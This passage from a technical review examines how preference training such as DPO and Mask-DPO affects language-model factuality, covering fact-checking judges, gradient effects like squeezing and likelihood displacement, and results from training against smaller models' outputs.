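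A perfect score on these tests would show only that a checker measures faithfulness to a document. MiniCheck compares a claim with a document, so an error in the document produces a wrong label. Missing facts are just as harmful. If the retrieved page doesn't mention where someone was born, every birthplace is unsupported, including the correct one.

### Asking a judge without a source

A developer with neither a reference answer nor a document can ask a language model whether an answer is true, but results from Min and colleagues are discouraging. Without Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT rated 90% of the facts in its own biographies as supported, while human annotators found that 58% were. Its F1 for finding unsupported facts was 25.4, compared with 80.2 when it had the passages.

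Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe these failures as silent, since nothing in the verdict reveals that the judge lacked the fact. Their remedy is to accept a verdict only when the judge's measured uncertainty, *U*, is at or below a threshold *t*. They choose *t* using examples with known answers, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts,

$$
R(t) = \mathbb{E}[\,W \mid U \le t\,],
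$$

stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. *W* is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if that doesn't help, it abstains.

With the error limit set at 20%, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 could reach about 45% of its verdicts on the trivia test TriviaQA without searching. That error rate is high for training labels, and a stricter limit would require the model to search more often. Retrieval looks hard to avoid for the obscure facts that small models get wrong.

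### Rejecting only the false sentences

Accurate checking does not solve another problem with long answers, which is that DPO rejects them whole. The quantity *s*(*y*) in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, is a sum over the answer's sentences *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on:

$$
s(y) = \sum_i s_i(y), \qquad s_i(y) = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(u_i \mid x, u_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_i \mid x, u_{<i})}
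$$

Suppose a small model writes a five-sentence biography with one wrong date. Training can lower the loss by making any of the five sentences less likely, including the four true ones. Similarly, if the chosen answer contains a false sentence, training makes the target model more likely to produce it.

Mask-DPO, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, leaves those sentences out of the loss:

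$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i\,:\,\text{true}} s_i(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{j\,:\,\text{false}} s_j(y_l)\Big)\Big]
$$

A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as true or false. The training loss includes only the true sentences in the chosen answer and the false sentences in the rejected one, while the others remain as context for the sentences after them.

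Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and tested it on 177 questions. They graded the answers with ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data, so they used FActScore as a second grader.

| Training data and method | True sentences | False sentences | Score by ANAH-v2 | Score by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama's own answers, plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
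| Llama's own answers, Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| InternLM2-7B's answers | 419 | 297 | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama's own answers, with a reference document for the chosen ones only | 877 | 1,347 | 39.4% | 16.2% |

Plain DPO more than halved the number of false sentences but also slightly reduced the number of true ones. With masking, the number of true sentences rose by about a fifth, as expected if plain DPO had been penalising true sentences. The methods rank in the same order on FActScore, but the gains are much smaller.

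The FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4% on biographies, which were not in the training data. The model improved there by writing less, with false facts per answer falling from 31.6 to 15.2 and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. Sentences are also a fairly coarse unit for the mask, because each must be treated as wholly true or wholly false. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

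The InternLM2-7B row is the paper's only test of training data sampled from another model. Those pairs still helped, but only about a third as much as the target's own answers did, by either grader. InternLM2-7B is nearly as large as the target, so this doesn't test a small generator. It also wrote both answers in each pair, so the result doesn't separate the effect of its errors from that of its chosen answers.

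### Pairing and filtering

In the last row of the table, the model had a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers. This should have made them more accurate, yet training on those pairs left the model less factual than before. Gu and colleagues suspect the cause was the difference between the prompts used for the chosen and rejected answers. By sentence count, the trained model wrote more than twice as much as the original, so it may have learned to imitate the length of the document-based answers. Pairing a small model's error with a large model's correct answer carries a similar risk, so it is safer to use a correct answer that is similar to the error in length and form, ideally one from the target model itself.

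Gu and colleagues drop a pair if the two answers are identical, the chosen one contains nothing correct, or the rejected one contains nothing false. A developer can also repair a reversed pair by swapping its labels, as Chaduvula and colleagues do.

A more ambitious filter selects errors by difficulty. Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) tried this with DPO in *Teaching with Lies*, but their HaluCheck models classify answers rather than write them. Given a question and a source text, each model labels an answer as factual or hallucinated. The researchers measured difficulty by MiniCheck's estimate of how well the source supported each false answer. They discarded answers scoring below 0.25 as too obvious and trained on the rest in order, from the least to the most convincing.

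With this order, the 3-billion-parameter detector reached an F1 of 75.9 on medical questions and 75.3 on a general test, against 69.4 and 63.1 with random selection. Discarding the obviously false answers raised the average F1 only slightly, from 74.3 to 75.6. When Pandit and colleagues also discarded the most convincing ones, with scores above 0.75, the average fell to 71.2. The 1-billion-parameter detector's F1 on medical questions also rose, from 52.8 to 66.4, but its accuracy was only 53%. A detector that flags every answer would get about the same F1 on a test with equal numbers of true and false answers.

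Pandit and colleagues also compared these deliberately false answers with wrong answers that a language model gave when simply asked the question. These ordinary errors are closer to what a small generator produces. The 3-billion-parameter detector was 78.2% accurate on medical questions after training on the deliberately false answers and 71.7% accurate after training on the ordinary errors. MiniCheck also scored the ordinary errors as less convincing on average.

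The same filter would be risky for a small model's sampled answers. The lies in these datasets are false by design, so a high MiniCheck score means that a lie is convincing. A sampled answer that hasn't been checked may score highly because it is true, so a developer who kept the "hardest" errors would be labelling true answers as false. Filtering by difficulty therefore makes sense only after a separate check has shown that the answer is false. Even then, MiniCheck's score measures how well a document seems to support an error, not how often the target model makes it.

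## How preference training acts on an unlikely wrong answer

A small generator makes some mistakes that the target model also makes and others that the target would almost never make. The DPO loss starts at the same value for both kinds of mistake, but rejecting them has different effects because of the loss's gradient.

### The DPO gradient

The gradient collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For a single pair, let Δ = *s*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *s*(*y*<sub>l</sub>), so that the loss is −ln σ(βΔ). The derivative of −ln σ(*u*) is −σ(−*u*), and the reference model's probabilities drop out because they never change. The chain rule then gives

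$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].
$$

Inside the brackets, one term raises the probability of the chosen answer and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. The factor σ(−βΔ) weights each pair by the probability that the target, used as a judge, currently gives to the wrong ordering. This weight is ½ for every pair at the start and falls to 0.1 once the margin βΔ reaches 2.2, so pairs that the target already separates count for less. The constant β scales the whole step. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without the weight, a model asked to summarise forum posts wrote the word "when" over and over.

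The weight does not depend on how likely the rejected answer is. Cutting one answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds as much to the margin as cutting another's from 0.60 to 0.006, since both are hundredfold reductions, though the first frees only about one percentage point of probability and the second about 59. The weight also multiplies both terms in the brackets, so when a rejected answer is easy to push down, the push towards the true answer soon weakens too.

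To see where the freed probability goes, it helps to look at the network's last step. The network gives each possible token *i* a score *z*<sub>i</sub>, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, π<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>). The slope of an answer's log-probability with respect to each logit is

$$
\frac{\partial \ln \pi_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = y] - \pi_i .
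$$

If both answers in the pair are single tokens, the π<sub>i</sub> terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving +1 for the chosen answer's logit, −1 for the rejected answer's, and 0 for all the others. If logits could move independently, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount, and leave the rest unchanged.

### A worked example with four answers

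Suppose a target model, when asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" with probability 0.30 and "Sydney", its most likely wrong answer, with probability 0.60. A small generator answers "Perth", which the target gives with probability 0.01. Other answers share the remaining 0.09. Training then raises Canberra's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's logit by 1. Raising Canberra's logit multiplies its probability by *e* (about 2.72) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

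| Change to the logits | Canberra | Sydney | Perth | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Canberra up | 0.538 | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| Canberra up, Perth down | 0.540 | 0.398 | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| Canberra up, Sydney down | 0.718 | 0.194 | 0.009 | 0.079 |
| Perth down | 0.302 | 0.604 | 0.004 | 0.091 |

Rejecting Perth adds almost nothing. Canberra's probability reaches 0.538 with no rejected answer and 0.540 with Perth rejected, while Sydney ends up very slightly more likely than with no rejected answer. Rejecting Sydney raises Canberra's probability to 0.718 and cuts Sydney's to less than a third of its starting value.

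The DPO loss does not reflect this difference, because the gap between the two logits grows by 2 in both cases. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598 each time. A developer who watched only the loss would think the model had learned the target equally well from both pairs.

When training only lowers the probability of Perth, Sydney rises to 0.604. The freed probability goes to the other answers in proportion to their existing probabilities, so Sydney gains twice as much as Canberra. More generally, removing a wrong answer of probability *p* can raise the true answer from *t* to at most *t*/(1 − *p*). Removing Perth can therefore raise Canberra to at most 0.303, while removing Sydney can raise it to 0.75.

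Real networks break the example's main assumption because they compute all their logits from shared parameters, so penalising one error can make others more or less likely. If the target represents Perth and Sydney similarly, perhaps as large cities on the Australian coast, lowering Perth's logit could also lower Sydney's. Canberra is also an Australian city, so its logit could fall too. The case for small generators assumes that training the target to reject thousands of errors it would seldom have made will also make it less prone to the errors it does make.

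In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found some evidence that preference training also affects answers that were not in the training data. During DPO, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than its rephrasings of the chosen ones. The effect of rejecting an answer therefore extends to paraphrases of it, although this does not establish that it extends to different false claims. Effects on answers outside the training data can also be harmful. Models trained by SFT became more likely to answer one question with the answer to another, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is one source of hallucination.

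### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland also identified a way in which rejecting an unlikely answer can make matters worse. If training only lowers ln π<sub>l</sub>, nothing cancels the π<sub>i</sub> terms in the slope. For a step of size η, the logits change by

$$
\Delta z_l = -\,\eta\,(1 - \pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\,\eta\,\pi_i \quad (i \neq l).
$$

The logits of the other answers rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. The rejected answer's logit falls further when that answer is less likely. With η at 1, it falls by 0.99 if the rejected answer is Perth, but by only 0.40 if it is Sydney.

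If "everything else" is treated as a single answer in the example, such a step against Perth raises Sydney's probability from 0.60 to 0.683 and lowers that of Canberra, the true answer, from 0.30 to 0.253, even though the step doesn't target Canberra directly. Applying the same step against Sydney instead lowers Sydney to 0.439 and raises Canberra to 0.442, putting Canberra narrowly ahead.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, training against an answer always makes it less likely and makes the most likely of the other answers more likely. The remaining answers usually lose probability, especially when the model was already confident in one answer and the rejected one was rare. They call this the squeezing effect.

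A DPO pair also has a chosen answer, and when both answers are single tokens following the same prompt, the upward push on the chosen answer exactly cancels the effect. The cancellation can fail for longer answers. If the rejected answer continues "Perth, on the west coast", training pushes down "on the west coast" in a context that never occurs in the chosen answer, so nothing offsets the push there. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the two contexts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

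Their experiments fit this account. They trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion on 5,000 examples from each of two general preference datasets. As DPO continued, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen answers, which declined more slowly than the rejected ones. The probability had moved to tokens the model already favoured. They summed the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer, and this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen answer itself had risen only from −130 to −90. The tracked answers lost probability faster when the model had gone through more SFT before DPO, as the theory predicts, since longer SFT makes a model more confident.

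Ren and Sutherland link the squeezing effect to repetitive text, but they did not measure whether answers became less true. The concern for factuality is that if the target model's most likely answer is false, squeezing will shift probability toward it.

### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability while the DPO loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) classes it as benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same word with a space in front, and as catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

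"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After SFT, the researchers used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability moved to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

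This could not happen in the four-answer example, where the chosen answer's probability always rises. Shared parameters account for the difference. A network computes each logit as the inner product of a vector **h**, which represents the prompt so far, and a vector **W**<sub>i</sub> belonging to token *i*. A DPO step moves **h** in the direction **W**<sub>w</sub> − **W**<sub>l</sub>, which changes every token's logit by an amount proportional to

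$$
\langle \mathbf{W}_i,\; \mathbf{W}_w - \mathbf{W}_l \rangle .
$$

Suppose for simplicity that one direction runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The step from "Never" to "No" is +1, towards agreement, so the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" change in the ratio −2 to −1 to +1. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

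For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$
\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle \mathbf{H}_w, \mathbf{H}_l \rangle - \lVert \mathbf{H}_w \rVert^2 ,
$$

where **H**<sub>w</sub> and **H**<sub>l</sub> are the sums of the vectors **h** over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the scores, the more the chosen answers' probabilities fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

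This complicates the choice of pairs for factuality training. Matching the true and false answers in length and form keeps the target model from learning style instead of truth, but the target may barely distinguish two answers that differ in a single date. A developer can't identify such pairs from wording alone, since the edit count was uninformative, and would have to compute the score with the target model. An error from a much weaker model may work better here if the target represents it as clearly different from the true answer.

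Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that sampling from the target model does not prevent displacement. They trained two models to refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of each model's own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on human-labeled pairs of answers from a variety of other models, which had a clearer contrast, caused no such fall.

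### How much the rejected answer matters

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared methods that lower the probability of bad answers, including DPO, with methods that only raise the probability of good ones. In tasks where good answers were short and the starting model rarely wrote short ones, DPO clearly beat SFT, which trained only on the preferred answers. When good answers were of average length, which the model already wrote, the two did about equally well. DPO also did better on general instruction-following data. Sampling fresh answers from the current model had a separate benefit, mainly when the starting model was unlikely to produce the best answers.

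By this reasoning, rejected answers should help most with questions that the target seldom answers correctly. But Tajwar and colleagues measured length or a reward model's score, not whether answers were true. The target can satisfy a reward for brevity by learning one habit that works on every prompt, whereas learning a fact about one city does little to help it answer questions about another.

When Tajwar and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on pairs of answers similar in quality, both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely, so probability moved to other answers. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on pairs from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They attribute the difference to the clearer contrast between the answers and the larger model's capacity.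 The result is encouraging for pairing a strong model's answers with a weak one's, but the target model and the dataset changed at the same time, so it does not isolate the effect of the contrast.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked how bad the rejected answer should be. If one distribution π<sub>w</sub> supplies the chosen answers and another, π<sub>l</sub>, independently supplies the rejected ones, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

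$$
\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).
$$

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers matter most. Two sets of rejected answers that differ only where π<sub>w</sub> is small can lead to similar models. A small generator's errors can also leave out the target model's most likely wrong answer. If that answer is "Sydney" and neither source ever writes it, its ratio in the formula is zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine how training changes its probability.

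To test this, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3-8B-SFT on prompts with five answers each, which a reward model had ranked from best to worst. The scores below are from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, after training on UltraFeedback, the larger of their two datasets. Before this training, the model scored 46.8.

| Best answer chosen, rejected answer varies | Score | Worst answer rejected, chosen answer varies | Score |
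|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58.7 | Low | 56.1 |
| Medium | 59.4 | Medium | 58.0 |
| Low | 58.6 | High | 61.3 |
| Worst | 62.2 | Best | 62.2 |

Better chosen answers steadily improve the score, by 6.1 points in all. Changing the rejected answers moves it by up to 3.6 points without a steady trend, although the worst rejected answers give the best result. On the smaller dataset, no combination scored more than 2.3 points above the untrained model. The rejected answers therefore seem to matter less than the chosen ones, but their effect on truthfulness is not negligible. The experiment varied the quality of the rejected answers, not how likely the target model was to write them, so it doesn't directly test the problem with Perth.

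Pan and colleagues also proved that, when the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the target, DPO with small β reduces to SFT on the chosen answers plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The four-answer example shows why. The target samples each answer *i* with probability π<sub>i</sub>, so the push-down lowers each logit by π<sub>i</sub> on average. Adding the +1 for Canberra gives a net change of 1 − π<sub>i</sub> for Canberra and −π<sub>i</sub> for every other answer, which is exactly the SFT direction. Discarding the correct samples makes the average step about 1.4 times as large but does not change its direction.

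One unit of that step raises Canberra to 0.589 and lowers Sydney to 0.321. Both are better than the 0.540 and 0.398 from rejecting Perth. So if errors did not generalise at all, a developer would do better to ignore the small model's mistake and train only on the right answer.

Results suggest that real models do learn something more from bad answers. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best answers scored 57.1 on TruthfulQA, and DPO with the same chosen answers and fresh rejected ones scored 58.0. DPO that instead rejected the worst of the fixed answers scored 62.2. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of a fixed dataset with on-policy pairs, scores for general conversation rose by almost five points, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7 and 56.4, respectively. These differences are modest and come from one target model and one test of truthfulness. The reward model that ranked the answers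 also judged overall quality. Still, the differences are hard to explain if training on an off-policy rejected answer changes only the probability of that answer.

### Remedies

A common remedy is to add a likelihood term for the chosen answer, which combines DPO with SFT:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].
$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the added term, which penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the example, the term also lowers Sydney's logit 60 times as fast as Perth's, supplying the downward pressure on Sydney that the pair itself lacks. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. Like all SFT, the added term can teach the target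 to guess if the chosen answers contain facts it never learned and are repeated enough, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. Before DPO, judges slightly preferred the answers of the model trained the usual way. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the new method's answers 69% of the time and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. In factuality training, this method would first teach the target model to state the small model's falsehoods. Ren and Sutherland used general conversation data, so they did not test this risk.

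Later work mostly tries to control the downward push. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trace squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply. They discourage movement in those directions by computing each update from slightly shifted parameters, and they shift only the output layer so that the extra computation is negligible. For models that also read images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to "easy negatives" and weakens the gradient from the rejected answer. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, argue for on-policy pairs because off-policy pairs tend to leave the dominant falsehood in place.

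Such controls are still needed when training uses fresh samples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws new answers from the target model at every iteration. It proposes scoring each token's influence on the others so that a developer can find harmful tokens before they affect the update.

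## Results of training against a smaller model's outputs

Researchers have reported large gains in several experiments that trained a model against a much smaller model's outputs, and developers have adopted the method. These gains are unexpected if a model learns little from rejecting errors it seldom makes, but they are mostly in skills other than factual recall. In almost all of these experiments, nobody checked whether the rejected answers were false, so the results reflect everything that distinguishes a small model's writing, not just its errors.

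### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues first tested delta learning on a countable feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer, and they tried to raise that average using only answers with two or three. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered it to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen and two-heading answers rejected raised it to 81.1, with a heading on nearly every word. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model trained to prefer three headings over two had learned that more headings were better, and it used far more than either training answer contained or any reader would need.

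The next experiment tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the target, wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. Because the target could already write the chosen answers, any gain had to come from their contrast with the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the target's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 62.7 and DPO on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. With the original pairs, the TruthfulQA score rose from 55.1 to 55.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance on a test of 817 questions.

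The gains were much larger in the main experiment, which started from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. The Tülu 3 developers had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. In their best version, Qwen2.5 3B generated every chosen answer and Qwen2.5 1.5B every rejected one, without a judge to score them. Removing duplicate prompts left 264,806 pairs.

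GPT-4o rated these chosen answers at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data. The trained models nevertheless did about equally well. The target model's average score over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the small models' pairs and to 63.0 with the original data.

### When a wider gap stops helping

Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap between the two generators should be, using seven sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a copy of Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 possible pairs. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each generator on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap was the difference between the two generators' average scores.

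Performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The 3B-over-1.5B pairs already had a larger gap than that, which may be why data from much stronger models added nothing. Pairs whose chosen answers came from the 1.5B model helped less than expected for their gap, probably because that model is much weaker than the target. Once the chosen answers were roughly as good as the target's own, improving them further made little difference.

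Unlike DPO, SFT helped only when a model stronger than the target wrote the answers. Even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved the target less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison may be unfair to SFT, since Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o.

Two pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the target worse. Training on them made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely, an instance of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the target's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. If they are right, a rejected answer has to be bad compared with the target's own answers, not just worse than the chosen one. That favours small generators, although the plateau suggests no benefit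 in picking the worst one available.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers, which can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space. The true label depends on which side of a plane the point lies, and a vector θ* at right angles to the plane defines it. A model is another vector θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two:

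$$
\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta, \theta^*).
$$

A model is always right if its vector points in the same direction as θ*, and right half the time if its vector is perpendicular to θ*. Two teachers label every input, and training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, these two changes cancel and the student doesn't change. On average, each step moves the student's vector in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one.

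The component of that difference along θ* has length α<sub>c</sub> − α<sub>r</sub>, where the subscripts stand for the chosen and rejected teachers. It points the right way whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one, even if both are worse than the student. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Training initially helps if

$$
\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0 \,\langle \mathbf{e}_0,\; \mathbf{e}_c - \mathbf{e}_r \rangle > 0 .
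$$

Here α<sub>0</sub> is the student's cosine, and **e**<sub>0</sub>, **e**<sub>c</sub> and **e**<sub>r</sub> represent the models' errors, which are the parts of the three vectors perpendicular to θ*. The first term is the useful signal, and the second is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random teacher pairs help once *d* exceeds 2,000.

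The theorem predicts only a modest gain. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the teachers' errors dominate and accuracy falls towards 57%. Some other factor must contribute to the 8-billion-parameter model's six-point gain.

The second term also raises κ, so training helps more, when the rejected teacher shares more of the student's errors than the chosen teacher does, and it lowers κ when the chosen teacher shares more. In the example, a cosine of only about 0.16 between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors would cancel the signal. Language models trained on similar text do share errors, so the theorem's assumption of random directions is the one least likely to hold in practice.

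### Recall and truthfulness

The average scores combine very different results on PopQA, which tests recall, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception or superstition.

| Starting model and preference data | Average of 11 tests | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, no preference training | 57.2 | 29.6 | 46.8 |
| + Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 29.9 | 52.1 |
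| + Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 30.3 | 54.2 |
| + Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| + same Qwen answers, GPT-4o labels | 62.9 | 31.5 | 62.4 |
| + original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 30.3 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT, no preference training | 50.0 | 23.6 | 48.6 |
| + Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 55.0 | 23.6 | 56.3 |

With the best small pair, Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 2.1 points on PopQA and 10.9 on TruthfulQA. OLMo-2-7B-SFT gained nothing on PopQA and 7.7 on TruthfulQA.

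The small gains in recall do not increase with the gap in knowledge between the paired generators. Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B score within 0.3 points of each other on PopQA, yet that pair gave the largest gain. In each of the other two pairs, the larger model scores more than five points above the smaller one, and the target gained only 0.3 and 0.7. If the target were learning from the contrast between known and unknown facts, the pairs with wider gaps should have given the larger gains. The chosen answers also did not add many new facts, since Qwen2.5 3B answers only about half as many PopQA questions correctly as the target does. Training may have made the target better at producing facts it had already learned.

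TruthfulQA is a poor guide to recall. In its multiple-choice form, a model does well by giving true statements a higher probability than popular falsehoods, so a higher score doesn't show that the model knows more or would invent fewer details in a biography. For example, before factuality training, Qwen2.5 3B scores 57.2 on TruthfulQA, ten points above Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but only 15.7 on PopQA, about half the larger model's score.

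With the best pair, the target scored about the same on TruthfulQA as the model that generated the chosen answers, so it may just have learned to answer as cautiously as that model. The results for the other two pairs are harder to explain this way. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.5B score 46.5 and 45.4, but the target trained on their answers reached 52.1. It could have gained this much without any new knowledge by becoming more likely to reject familiar-sounding claims in general, though Geng and colleagues did not test for this.

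Relabelling the same Qwen answers with GPT-4o reversed about a fifth of the labels and raised the TruthfulQA score by another 4.7 points, while recall barely changed. This suggests that labelling answers by model size misses some of the possible improvement. However, GPT-4o judged overall quality, so the result is only indirect evidence that checking answers for truth would help.

When Geng and colleagues read through their pairs, they found that on knowledge questions, the larger model sometimes differed from the smaller one by giving more detail. A model that learns from these pairs to add detail may also add false claims. Neither test would detect this likely side effect. FActScore would be a better test, but Geng and colleagues did not use it.

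### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

*Olmo 3* gives recall scores before and after preference training for four models. Two of them, the Think models, reason at length before answering. Their preference data consist entirely of pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since a wrong answer among the rejected ones could provide a useful contrast.

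The researchers turned to these pairs because imitation had stopped improving the model. More SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average score of a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO with the same answers as preferred examples and Qwen3-0.6B's answers as rejected ones raised it to 72.9.

The other two, the Instruct models, answer without long reasoning. Their data combine size-labelled pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and with some longer conversations. PopQA scores changed as follows:

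| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Think 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

DPO raised every score by about four or five points, more than in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. For Think 32B, copying facts from the chosen answers can't explain much of the gain, because Qwen3-32B itself scores only 30.7, below the target's score before DPO. Random variation in the model's answers is also unlikely to explain it, since the developers found that PopQA scores typically vary by only about 0.16 points between repeated runs.

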